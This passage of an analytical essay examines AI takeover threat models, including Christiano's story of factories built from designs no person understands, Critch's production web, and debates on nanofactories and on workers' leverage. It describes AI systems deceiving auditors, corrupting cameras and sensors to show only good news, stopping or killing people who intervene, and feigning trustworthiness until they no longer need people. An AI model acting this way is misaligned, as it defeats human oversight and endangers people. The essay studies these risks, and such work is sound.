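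People fix these problems competently. When someone later corrects an audit, developers train the AI systems on the corrected figures and add a large penalty. They also audit the auditors and install hundreds of cameras, so that corrupting one camera achieves nothing. The AI systems learn to make sure that nothing looks suspicious, now or a year later.

The automated factories end up making mostly parts for other automated factories. New industrial centres grow in places where few people used to live, and most of their output goes into construction several steps removed from anything a person uses. Chief executives still decide what to delegate, and they sound well informed because AI assistants supply their talking points. People could still shut everything down, or leave the new factories idle while experts worked out what they were for. But a country that did either alone would become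 militarily irrelevant, and most people are healthier and richer than ever.

Inspectors who eventually take a factory apart find huge numbers of robots and components they don't understand. They can trace a machine along the supply chain and still not learn its purpose. Tracing the supply chain of Leonard Read's pencil leads to people who can explain their part, but these inspectors find only more machines. To learn whether a plant makes household goods or weapons, they have to ask another AI system, which has learned in training to prevent any report of trouble above all else. At the end of the story, AI systems take over the sensors and data centres, replace the incoming data with data that always shows good news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

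### How likely Christiano thought it was

Christiano's story differs from his own forecast. In it, alignment is harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently and the outcome is worse. He put each of the main assumptions at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile, meaning he saw a roughly 10 to 20 per cent chance of things turning out at least that far from his central guess in that direction. The figures apply to each assumption separately, so they don't give a probability for the whole story.

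He thought one of the least realistic parts was that the AI systems keep seeking good evaluations from people, when training might instead have left them with some unrelated goal. In that case, he expected the failure to look different and usually come earlier. He also doubted that society would be so competent, and could imagine a messier version in which AI systems commit fraud everywhere and the institutions that should correct it collapse.

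In the story, the world goes from seeming slightly strange to being changed beyond recognition over about three years. Christiano guessed that this would take between 3 and 30 years, and three felt a bit fast to him. He found the story much scarier if the change was faster and much less scary if it was slower, because slower change would give people longer to solve the problems. If the number of factories doubled every year and none closed, seven out of eight would always be less than three years old. If it doubled every five years, about a third would be. In a December 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano guessed that it would take one to five years to get from AI that doubles human productivity to AI that makes human labour essentially obsolete.

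### Four premises

Without its plot, the story rests on an argument with four premises:

1. AI systems will design better factories than any that people understand.
2. Competition will punish anyone who waits to understand a design before building it.
3. People will therefore check factories by their results instead of understanding them.
4. Results can keep looking good while people lose control.

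Someone who accepts everything except the last premise should expect factories that people cannot follow, but has little reason to fear them.

### Would the best designs be unintelligible?

In an earlier interview, Christiano gave the example of an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator to physicists and defends it with a physics argument they can't follow. The physicists can approve the design and see whether it works, or refuse because they don't understand it. If they always refuse for that reason, they permanently give up many things AI could do for them.

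How much people give up by refusing designs they cannot understand depends on how much worse the best understandable design is. Simplifying one of the gravitational-wave detector designs described earlier halved its sensitivity. A laboratory might accept that loss to have an instrument it understood, but a company might not accept a factory that produced half as much.

Some readers of Christiano's story doubted that factories would become so mysterious. One pointed out that computer systems are already very complex, yet someone understands each layer. This reader expected that even if mining robots looked like a mixture of animals and abstract art, people would still have reports on each design's performance for its cost. Another said that a car, however complicated, is still a box with wheels and an engine.

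Christiano replied that he had in mind a situation where people relate to machines as they now relate to ecosystems, while AI systems understand those machines very well. He agreed that reports about outcomes provide a kind of understanding, but said this kind scared him because such reports are a poor way to learn about dangers that involve the whole system.

A more hopeful objection is that AI able to design a factory should also be able to explain it. The story allows for this by giving people extremely good AI tutors. They are better educated than ever, but industry changes far faster than they can learn. So the premise requires only that designs change faster than engineers can learn to understand them. Nobody has yet tested whether this would happen with whole factories.

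### The price of waiting

Suppose two companies can each double their capacity in a year, but one first spends six months studying each new design, so its doublings take 18 months. After six years, the hasty company has 64 times its original capacity and the careful one has 16 times. The careful company could avoid the delay by studying the next design while it builds the current one, but only if the next design is ready early and does not change in the meantime.

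The same applies to countries. In the story, AI systems can show the American government good forecasts of what would happen if it stopped and China did not. People pass new regulations and sign treaties, but they strongly prefer measures that don't make them less competitive, and AI systems can identify these measures for them. Because nobody is dying, they conclude that the treaties work. One reader asked how they could even know that nobody is dying, since people already depend on the news to learn what is happening elsewhere.

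The best objection to this premise is that very few governments would have to agree to stop competing. A commenter in a related discussion argued that the United States, its allies and China control most of the AI and computing industry. These governments regulate companies and invade small countries over much smaller threats than possible human extinction, and they have so far avoided nuclear war with one another. If their AI advisers honestly warned them that competition would kill everyone, including their own leaders, they would have the power and the motive to stop it.

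That argument holds only if the advisers are honest. In Christiano's story the advisers are AI systems with the same flaw as the rest, so the warnings either never come or are mixed with so many false ones that people stop listening. Governments might also act on weaker evidence than a clear warning from a machine, but they would have to accept real losses to avoid a danger they could not demonstrate.

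Competition may not be the whole explanation. Christiano has said that perhaps a third of the problem would remain without it, because most people want nicer things next year and would use AI as soon as it was practical. A company with no rivals could still choose the unexplained factory because it is cheaper.

### When nobody has time to read

In a 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano conceded that people already rely on results nearly everywhere. He said that if someone showed him an Amazon warehouse, he could not explain what was going on, but he trusts that somebody had reasons for arranging it that way. He does not think it is inherently bad if only AI systems understand something. The difference from today is that no person would have those reasons. He also expects that the less companies understand an AI system's decisions, the more they will train it by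 rewarding how those decisions turn out.

Software companies already provide evidence about what happens to checking when AI increases output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer within a year. The average active developer made 21 changes a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90 per cent of changes as written by AI.

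Programmers normally read one another's changes before adding them to the product. The number of changes at this company grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, and the share that a person approved without comment stayed at about half.

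Together these figures imply that people reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, and that the number no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Reviewers seem to have had too much to read, rather than to have been careless about AI's work in particular. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review, and they received about 9 per cent more comments.

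The share of changes that were reverts, meaning they undid an earlier change, fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that reverts are a short-term measure and miss many defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. They also chose an unusually favourable company, with no limits on its spending on AI tools, and they cannot attribute the whole doubling to AI. Their estimates of AI's effect range from about 1.5 times to the full 2.09 times.

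*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, published in October 2026, gives a more mixed picture. It covers publicly available AI software from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and this rate barely changed after AI agents arrived. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap vanished after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors account for much of it. Among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the human review rate fell below 30 per cent. It had been only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before these tools were in use, so part of the difference between them and other contributors comes from how they already worked.

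Both studies support the premise that, at least in some places, people read a smaller share of the work when machines produce more of it. In both cases, the code was still understandable. Programmers could have read the unreviewed changes with more time, and the company could have hired more reviewers.

Software is an imperfect guide to factories for other reasons too. A programmer can often undo a bad change in minutes, and can therefore reasonably approve it first and look for problems later. Nobody can undo a badly designed furnace that quickly, so factory owners have more reason to study a design in advance. They also have far fewer designs to study. A developer at this company produced about 44 changes a month, whereas a factory takes months to build even in the fastest forecasts, and officials usually have to approve it. But software tests are fast and cheap, while a fault in a factory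 may take years to appear, so good early results would be weaker evidence about a factory than about a program.

### Good news on every camera

Even if people stopped understanding factories, they might catch dangerous ones by testing the results thoroughly. One reader of Christiano's story argued that a car designed by AI would be unlikely to hide a machine gun, since the gun would add weight and cost without improving the car's score. The reader thought the AI would more likely remove a piece of the frame that no crash test required, and passengers would then die in crashes they would have survived in an older car. Once people noticed, they could add a test and have a new design the same week.

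Christiano argued that this kind of repair can teach an AI system either of two lessons. In his 2023 talk, he imagined a system that disables a server and gets a low score from a person who notices. Training on that score might produce a system that leaves servers alone, or one that keeps people from finding out and lowering the score. Both systems would avoid the penalty, and Christiano said it was very unclear which one training would produce. In his discussion of the story, he added that efforts to eliminate near misses could turn them into full catastrophes, because the remaining failures would be the ones nobody had detected.

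Another commenter asked why rival AI inspectors would not expose the plot, since taking over the world's cameras without leaving a trace would be a huge undertaking and an inspector could earn a large reward for reporting it. Christiano replied that if an inspector could explain the danger to people, rivalry among AI systems would hardly be necessary, because people would already have trained some systems to explain risks to them. The takeover in his story therefore has to use plans that don't look clearly bad to people even after every catch has been pointed out. Such a plan might depend on tiny machines with complicated behaviour, or on interactions between computer systems that would be impractical to simulate or test. He called this one of the big ways the story was more pessimistic than his usual expectations.

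The story includes AI watchdogs, but they are useless. Some investigate a warning and report no problem. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but cannot demonstrate it in terms people would understand. If one factory in 100 is dangerous, and the sceptical watchdogs raise the alarm about all 100 while the others raise it about none, people still cannot tell which factory to close.

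Christiano's answer is more convincing for a whole economy than for a single plant. If a watchdog suspected that a motor plant could make weapons, it could ask the owners to load a particular file and see what the plant produced. People could understand that demonstration without understanding the machinery. It would be much harder to demonstrate that 10,000 ordinary-looking plants, each harmless by itself, could together shut people out.

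Asked why the AI systems all seemed to be on the same side, Christiano said that they compete all the time, as the marketing systems of two burger chains would compete for customers. But he said many of them would do well in a world where people were permanently deceived, and he had no strong view on whether they would need an explicit agreement to create such a world.

This premise depends on what the AI systems are trying to do and on what people fail to understand. Christiano confirmed that every machine in his story is misaligned, because each one looks for plans that people will later judge to be good, whether or not they are. If the machines were trying to help, people could understand the factories just as little and come to no harm. He expects AI systems to police other AI systems in good futures as well as bad ones. People who could not follow the work would have trouble telling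 which kind of future they were in, unless they found a reliable way to get AI systems to reveal what they know. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge.

People would also have trouble changing course. Christiano told Filan that people who regretted relying on AI would have nobody comparably efficient to take over the work, and that by the time they were sure something was wrong, the AI systems might be able to stop them. He did not expect a war between people and machines in most cases. He compared humanity to a very rich person whose instructions to subordinates are never quite carried out, and who cannot work out whom to hold responsible.

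### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, published similar stories in 2021 that put more weight on competition. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, companies adopt software that advises managers, then let it manage. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind. Largely automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities start to trade mostly with one another. They include manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, a site, electricity and a few 3D printers to start with.

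This network, which Critch calls a production web, eventually needs nothing from outside companies. Its firms switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, so auditors who relied on bank records learn very little. Directors cannot tell whether their companies "are serving or merely appeasing humanity". The web also sells people excellent goods very cheaply, which makes it hard to convince a court that anyone has been harmed. In the end it uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines do not.

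Critch retells the story with the details changed, and it ends the same way each time. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the factories, and stricter countries either relax their own rules or decline. He compares the process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The group arrives no matter who leads, and anyone who wanders off hurries to catch up. This can happen without any company or AI system intending harm, because competition to produce more keeps the process going whoever carries out each step.

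Christiano and others objected that the AI systems in these stories are misaligned in the ordinary way. He asked why an automated chief executive that wanted to benefit its shareholders would not warn the board that everyone was heading for disaster. Critch answered that the board would already have told it to stop checking in, because the meetings made the company too slow to compete. Every board would want the others to slow down, but they would have failed to reach an agreement. Christiano replied that a system that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting further from what they want is still misaligned, and is a standard example of the failure that alignment research is meant to prevent.

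Christiano and Critch disagree partly about what counts as an aligned system, since Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and allows that the systems he describes have too little of it. But the disagreement affects what people should do. If Christiano is right, making each AI system trustworthy would prevent most of the harm, since a trustworthy system would warn its owners and help them negotiate. Critch thinks researchers should work more on agreements between companies and countries, because firms already have strong reasons to make their own systems obedient. He estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until it caused human extinction.

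The two stories also differ in why people cannot follow the factories. Christiano's inspectors look at the machines and do not understand them. Critch's directors might have understood, but they gave up the meetings where someone could have explained, and the auditors lost their records. Better explanations from AI would help the inspectors, but the directors would first need a way to slow down without being driven out of business, which even a complete understanding of their factories would not provide.

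## Who would build the first nanofactory

In Christiano's and Critch's stories, machines take over industry one factory at a time, which gives people years to notice. A nanofactory, a proposed device that would build products by placing molecules exactly, could copy itself within hours if K. Eric Drexler's calculations are right. People might then build only the first one and would have very little time to correct a mistake in it.

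### How a nanofactory would work

Chemists usually mix substances and let the molecules collide at random until enough of them react. In a nanofactory, tiny tools would hold reactive molecules and press each one against a chosen spot, so that a bond forms only there. Researchers call this mechanosynthesis. The tools would make small parts, larger machinery would join these into bigger parts, and a data file would specify the finished product. The raw materials would be common chemicals.

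A review of the field by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy lists the performance Drexler proposed in his book *Nanosystems*. The tools would position molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of an atom, and each device would perform more than a million operations a second. The factory would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, which is about two hours and 47 minutes. Production systems could double their capital in the same time, so a nanofactory could build another nanofactory.

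A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms. A device that places a million atoms a second places 10 billion in 10,000 seconds, so the factory would need about 5 million billion devices to place a kilogram of carbon in that time. Nobody could make that many individually, but if the devices copied themselves, doubling every 10,000 seconds, there would be enough in about six days. Ordinary robots, by comparison, might double about once a year.

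The calculation assumes that every device gets enough energy and materials and makes almost no mistakes. If a device contains a billion atoms and its maker misplaces one in a million, the new device starts with a thousand faults. According to Open Philanthropy, a review by the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations but concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speeds, error rates and efficiencies such systems would reach. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and reported no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible. Its criticism seems to concern Drexler's earlier idea of small, mobile assemblers, so it may not apply to a fixed factory.

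### What laboratories can do in 2026

A tool that places an atom has to hold it with a chemical bond that breaks at the right moment and leaves the atom behind. Sceptics long argued that atoms would stick to the tool. In the 2000s, Freitas and Merkle led a project that aimed to have nanofactories on sale by 2030, and they simulated tools for placing pairs of carbon atoms on diamond. In one set of simulations, a germanium-tipped tool failed to leave the carbon behind in four runs out of five, and a silicon-tipped tool failed every time. In a later simulation, the germanium tool always worked.

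Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, joined the project to do the experiments. After ten months his group had only a few poor images of the diamond surface, so they could not have seen whether a tool had worked. They switched to silicon, which is much easier to clean and image.

Researchers have since made much more progress with silicon. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) described a method that uses a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument that can sense and move single atoms. Its 60 authors, including Freitas and Merkle, are all at the Ottawa company CBN Nano Technologies. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the company had placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites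 on a silicon crystal.

Future Timeline (2026) explains how the method gets around the old objection about sticking. The two carbon atoms start as part of the tool molecule. When the tool meets a prepared site, the carbon bonds to the silicon, and as the tool pulls away, its bond to the carbon breaks. In June the company went further, adding carbon atoms and removing silicon ones to produce a range of small structures that nobody had reported before (*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, 2026).

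In 2023, a computational physicist reviewed the diamond project and noted that it had never placed even a few carbon atoms. The physicist guessed that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research. CBN's results weaken one reason for that guess, although the company placed its carbon on silicon, not diamond. They are much weaker evidence that anyone can build a whole device this way. If a microscope placed one pair of atoms every minute without a break, it would need about 950 years to build a device of a billion atoms.

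Other groups start from larger or softer materials. In DNA origami, researchers design DNA strands that fold themselves into chosen shapes. *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) reports that stability and large-scale manufacture are still obstacles. *Atomic Machines exits stealth with $250M and a 50-microsecond switch* (Popa, 2026) describes a company that has raised $250 million for a system that builds micro-machines directly from code. Despite the company's name, the machines' parts are thousands of atoms across. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) still calls the nanofactory a long-term goal.

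### Three ways to build the first one

CBN's researchers choose their experiments and can explain them. If people continued this way until they had a nanofactory, they would have built it themselves and understood the work. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, his co-author on the 2004 nanofactory design, told Open Philanthropy that this might take a decade, given large investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three experts it consulted, including Moriarty and the physicist Richard Jones, expected it to take longer. Drexler blamed slow progress on the lack of agreement about whether the technology was feasible, while Jones thought the science was hard.

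People might also build the first nanofactory from an AI system's design without understanding it. Technicians would prepare molecules to a specification, combine them at the stated temperature and report what happened, much as the crews in the earlier example assembled a motor plant from numbered parts. They could describe every step but might not know what the device would do.

Robots in automated laboratories could do the physical work instead. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that manipulates individual molecules to build materials. Ventura mentions laboratories where software and robots plan and conduct experiments. People could follow this work if scientists chose the material and could explain the steps, but not if the software chose designs that no scientist could explain.

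These labels describe only the first nanofactory. However people got the first one, machines would physically build the second. At Drexler's speed, ten doublings would take 28 hours and cut the human-built share to about 0.1 per cent. People who wanted to keep following the work would have to decide in advance whether to allow changes to the design.

### Could a superintelligence skip most of the research?

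Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that a superintelligence could get self-replicating nanotechnology quickly, with people carrying out a design they don't understand. His argument has four premises:

1. Molecular machines that copy themselves and can make much more than living cells can are physically possible.
2. A superintelligence could design them with few experiments.
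3. Existing laboratories could make the first parts.
4. The first working device could make everything else.

If all four are true, an AI system would need human workers only briefly and would not have to wait for robots.

Living cells prove that molecular machines can copy themselves. But *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA* points out that there is no similar proof for complex manufacturing with atomic precision. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that the number of possible designs is vast, and that showing nanofactories are impossible would mean ruling out all of them.

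The physicist who reviewed the diamond project partly agrees. The physicist puts the chance that some self-replicating machine could be more impressive than bacteria at over 95 per cent, but puts the chance for machines made of diamond-like material at between 0 and 10 per cent. In simulations, the project's tools fused when they met, or pulled hydrogen atoms off one another and stopped working. A reader of the review put the chance for diamond-like machines at about 80 per cent, so the two disagree mainly about the material.

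However, a machine slightly better than a bacterium would not be enough for Yudkowsky's argument. To manage without people, an AI system would also need a supply of computer chips, and one commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong* saw no obvious way to make them with engineered biology. The argument therefore depends on a machine that can make computers, which nobody has shown to be possible at this scale.

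Critics object more strongly to the idea of designing such a machine with few experiments. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that no designer, however intelligent, can work without data. An engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because manufacturers have already tested every chip on it, but nobody has tested the parts of a nanomachine in that way. Physicists know the laws that govern those parts, but exact calculations become impractical for large systems. The designer would therefore need good laboratories, a series of prototypes and detailed reports on how each one failed.

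Yudkowsky answered that this style of reasoning would have led people in 2008 to say that even a superintelligence could not work out how proteins fold. He had considered protein folding the hardest step toward nanotechnology, and had claimed only that a superintelligence could solve it for specially chosen proteins. AlphaFold 2, which is far short of superintelligence, later learned to predict the shapes of natural proteins in general.

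AlphaFold 2 is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what computers cannot predict, but it is weaker evidence that a designer could skip experiments. It learned from a database of measured protein shapes, and no such database exists for nanomachines. A commenter added that you cannot tell from a protein's predicted shape how it will interact with others, and that small errors accumulate. If a design has 1,000 parts that must all work, and each prediction is 99.9 per cent reliable, the whole design has a 37 per cent chance of working. If each prediction is 99 per cent reliable, the chance is about 1 in 23,000.

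A clever designer could improve those odds by choosing parts whose behaviour is easy to predict, adding spares, and preparing several designs at once. It would also need detailed simulations only for the basic parts. Chip designers, for example, model a transistor in detail once and then treat it as a simple component. Drexler has made a similar point about steel. Engineers measure the strength of a particular grade by pulling on a sample until it breaks, rather than calculating it from the laws of physics, and then use the measurement in calculations for any number of bridges and cars. The designer may therefore need only a few experiments, but somebody would still have to do them.

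The diamond project shows the risk of relying on simulation. Its simulations disagreed about whether the germanium tool would work. In the experiments, the researchers had a different problem, because they could hardly see the surface. A superintelligence might have foreseen this, since known physics partly explained why diamond is hard to image, but it could not have been sure of foreseeing every such problem.

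### How much time AI could save

Laboratories can already make DNA and proteins to order, so biological molecules would be a natural material for the first parts. Drexler favours starting with soft machines made from these molecules and using them to build harder ones. Jones doubts that this step would work. The physicist who reviewed the diamond project asked why a flexible biological device would hold a sticky tool any better than a computer-controlled microscope does.

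Even if the laboratories could make the parts, people would still work at human speed. A commenter who knows Drexler's work doubted that AI would speed up nanotechnology more than tenfold. Many experiments use the product of an earlier one, and checking results is slow because the microscopes are so sensitive to vibration. The commenter also expected early devices to need unusually pure ingredients and to break down often, so researchers would need several generations of design.

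A tenfold limit on the speedup makes sense if thinking takes up nine-tenths of the time. In a 30-year programme with 27 years of thinking and three years of experiments that have to happen one after another, an AI system that did all the thinking instantly would still take three years. If the experiments took 15 of the 30 years, it could at most halve the total.

A reader of the physicist's review countered with a scenario in which a million superintelligences had a cooperative country at their disposal. People would do only manual work, and they could build an automated laboratory in a year or two. The reader gave about a 50 per cent chance that this would produce a very powerful device like a nanofactory within a few years. The physicist thought the scenario was unlikely and still expected experiments to be the bottleneck. Neither had data to support a figure, and both admitted they were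 guessing.

It matters whether building the first nanofactory takes a few days or a few years. If it takes a few days, an AI system could have one before anyone had converted a car plant. If it takes three years, robot factories might double two or three times, on the estimates given earlier, and the country that supplied all the workers could have supplied robots too.

### Could a small group do without the rest of the economy?

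In November 2008, Yudkowsky debated his last premise, that the first device could make everything else, with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange. In the post "Total Nano Domination", Yudkowsky pointed out that a software company with brilliant tools still has to buy chips and electricity, so it can improve only as fast as its suppliers allow. A nanofactory could make its own solar cells, and any atoms around it would be "an unlimited supply of perfectly machined spare parts". Its closure could then come close to 100 per cent.

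Yudkowsky imagined a hundred groups racing to build self-replicating machines, with the winner a week ahead of the others. At Drexler's replication speed, a week is long enough for 60 doublings, although materials or energy would run out well before then. But Yudkowsky then argued against this scenario. The winner would still need to design weapons or some other means of control, and a week might be too short. Self-replication would also develop gradually, with machines able to make 25 per cent of themselves, then 50, 90 and 99. By the time one country had a complete system, its rivals would have nearly complete ones and would still have nuclear missiles.

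Yudkowsky was willing to believe that nanotechnology could arrive gradually, mainly because he expected design to remain difficult after manufacturing became easy. He thought *Nanosystems* was suitably cautious except about finding faults. Drexler assumes that a broken part fails visibly, immediately and without side effects, but parts rarely fail this way.

He still thought a race would become less stable as each competitor brought more of its supply chain inside its own factory. Today, a laboratory that improves a battery by 50 per cent has to wait years for somebody to manufacture it. With nanofactories, a rival army might have the new battery in all its weapons within five minutes.

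In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) had already argued that people who write about the future expect too much self-sufficiency. Small tribes once made almost everything they used, but people have since become rich by specialising and trading across the world. He estimated that manufacturing made up about 15 per cent of the economy, including about 5 per cent for physical capital. Control over atoms could by itself make only the capital cheap. Saving most of the remaining 10 per cent would require automating everything else in the factory, including quality control, waste disposal and recovery from errors. Hanson thought this would take far better AI than existed at the time.

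In the 2008 comments, Yudkowsky agreed that automation would probably increase gradually, with human operators looking after larger and larger systems until some needed no operators. But he expected a strong incentive to remove the last operators, since having to wait for people would keep a factory from running at full speed. Hanson replied that full automation need not mean local production, because one automated plant could specialise in motors and another in chips, and they could ship parts to each other. In a later post, *Whither Manufacturing?*, he concluded that nanotechnology gives no general reason to expect more local production. *Social Scenarios* describes part of the trade-off: a more general plant needs fewer kinds of inputs and less retooling, but it costs more to design.

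Hanson's argument is convincing for companies that want to make money, but less so for an AI system that wants to be independent of people. Hanson accepts that self-sufficiency is physically possible and asks whether its benefits would be worth the cost. An AI system that expected people to switch it off might accept major disadvantages to become self-sufficient. Even if self-sufficiency increased its nanofactory's doubling time from three hours to a week, the nanofactory could still double 52 times in a year, as long as it had materials and energy.

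A superintelligence would also supply the advanced AI that Hanson thought was missing. The remaining difficulty is closure, the ability of the nanofactory to make all of its own parts. If it had to import even one kind of chip, the supplier's employees would still have some influence over what happened.

### A gradual build-up or a sudden prototype

Yudkowsky's argument would matter much less if robot factories came first. In September 2021, he and Christiano debated whether a very powerful AI system would follow years of weaker ones that had already transformed the economy. Christiano expected the earlier systems to do nearly everything the very powerful one could, only more slowly. If one system could make a huge leap in a day, he argued, a system from some years earlier could have done it in a month, and so would have made the leap first. By then investors would have put trillions into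 the technology, and no small team could easily pull ahead of them.

Yudkowsky doubted that so much money would flow, because regulations stop companies from using AI to transform housing, medicine or transport. He asked where there was room for a general AI revolution. Christiano answered, "factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines". He agreed that some governments might refuse to allow these but thought it unlikely that all of them would.

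Yudkowsky did not think that heavy investment would settle the matter. He pointed out that the Wright brothers' aircraft accounted for a tiny part of transport spending, and the first nuclear reactor for a small part of military research. Inventors often make breakthroughs in areas that big investors have neglected. He expected a "weird powerful prototype" to jump ahead in the same way, even if AI was already a large industry.

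He also used the reactor to show how a small improvement can have a huge effect. Each generation of neutrons in a reactor triggers the next. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 in the next generation, the number falls to less than 1/20,000 of the original after 10,000 generations. If they produce 1,001, it grows about 22,000-fold. Similarly, self-replicating machines increase in number only if each makes, on average, more than one copy of itself before it wears out.

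But machines just below that threshold could still be valuable. A nanofactory that made 90 per cent of its own parts would be worth a fortune to a chip company, which could buy the other 10 per cent. Companies would so have a reason to sell partial versions, as Christiano's view predicts. Yudkowsky expected that people whose AI system could almost design a useful nanofactory might keep it secret, because a demonstration would attract unwelcome attention before the design was good enough to help them. Such secrecy is more plausible for a design on a computer than for working machines that customers would pay for.

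Developments up to late 2026 fit Christiano's order better. Humanoid robots have sorted brackets on car production lines, while the most advanced mechanosynthesis work moves a few atoms at a time. This is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky, since his prototype would break the trend. Christiano complained in 2021 that he and Yudkowsky disagreed on few predictions that anyone could check in advance. Yudkowsky agreed that a large AI industry without a sudden leap would surprise him only mildly.

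Another commenter on Yudkowsky's argument thought it plausible that a sufficiently powerful superintelligence could design nanotechnology with almost no experiments. The commenter considered this mostly unimportant, because weaker AI systems would have made human workers obsolete before anyone built a superintelligence that powerful. If so, Yudkowsky could be wrong about what happens first even if he is right about what a superintelligence could do.

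### What follows from the order

If macroscopic robots come first, they can build and run the laboratories. *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process* lists humanoid robots and more flexible factories among the developments that would weaken its case, because they would let an AI system do the experiments without people. Machines would probably build the first nanofactory, and people could follow the work only if they understood what the robots were trying to make.

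By that time, a nanofactory might add speed but not independence. *If Drexler Is Wrong* argues that robot factories that copy themselves could replace human civilisation even if nanofactories are impossible. One reply accepted this but pointed out that an AI system that needed robots would have to build mines, factories and ships, which people would notice. People might then get two or three chances to correct its goals, whereas a system that could copy itself in a closet might leave them only one. The same reply warned that the AI system would have every reason to appear trustworthy and helpful until the factories could run without people, and the extra time would help only if people were willing to use it.

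If nanofactories come first, then until the first device works, AI systems will still depend on technicians to prepare samples and on others to keep the power on. The AI systems could then stop needing these people within days, without a long period in which robots gradually take over the mines and chip plants. Cotra allows for this microscopic route to self-sufficient AI, and slow progress in robotics would not rule it out.

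Lee's indicators all concern humanoids, so they would give no warning of a nanofactory. Observers would have to watch whether researchers can stack atoms into solid structures, run thousands of tools at once and use those tools to make more tools. The experts who spoke to Open Philanthropy thought a sudden jump in dangerous capabilities was extremely unlikely to surprise close observers of the field, unless a secret project produced it. They were judging a field in which humans did the research at human speed.

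## What control people keep while their labour is needed

However fast robots or nanofactories multiply later, AI systems will at first need people to pour concrete, run chip plants or prepare samples. Workers who object to what they are building could make this safer by refusing to continue, but only if the work cannot go on without them, they can tell what they are building, enough of them would refuse together, and refusing would not harm them too much.

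### Stopping the work

Workers in South Korea tested some of these premises in 2026, although their disputes were mainly about pay. In June, the union of workers who deliver ready-mixed concrete went on strike. *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* (Chen, 2026) describes disruption at major chip plant construction sites, including reports that work on Samsung and SK Hynix plants had stalled. Delivering concrete takes far less specialist knowledge than making chips, but builders need concrete for every plant and cannot stockpile it wet. A small group can therefore hold up a very advanced project if everyone else has to wait for its work.

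Governments sometimes restrict strikes. Samsung Biologics makes drugs under contract for other companies, and its union represents roughly 4,000 people. About 400 of them began a partial strike on 6 November, but a court had ruled that key manufacturing must continue at normal levels (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Biologics labor dispute drags on as union stages another strike*). The risk of major disruption was therefore fairly low. A government that considered robot factories essential to its defence could restrict strikes there too.

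A strike that costs a company money also gives it a reason to replace workers with robots. *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage* (Saleem, 2026) links Samsung's reported plan for chip plants without workers to an expensive dispute over bonuses. This is a technology site's reading of Samsung's motives, so it is weak evidence about why the company wants such plants. Once robots can build more robots without help, which Cotra expects within about ten years and Lee within about fifty, a strike would not stop them from doing so.

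### Knowing what to refuse

Workers can refuse a dangerous project only if they know what the finished factory could do, and an employer can easily keep this from them by dividing up the work, as in the earlier example of the motor plant. Most of the people who enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, during the Second World War did not know that they were helping to make an atomic bomb, and they could do their jobs well without knowing it.

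Workers could instead agree to refuse any job whose purpose nobody will explain. They would not need engineering knowledge, but refusing could be expensive. If one unexplained project in 100 is dangerous, they would give up their wages on 99 harmless projects to stop it. An AI system with hidden goals could also give them a false explanation, so they would need someone they trusted to check it.

Even people who know what they are building may not be able to stop it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos and understood its purpose. He left in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb, and the project continued without him.

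### Refusing together

Suppose a plant has 1,000 technicians and cannot run if 300 of them leave. If 400 privately want to leave, but each expects only 100 others to join, all 400 may stay. A union can solve this by telling each worker what the others will do. That would be harder in the special economic zones of *AI 2027*, where an AI system watches through every worker's phone and could notice anyone trying to organise.

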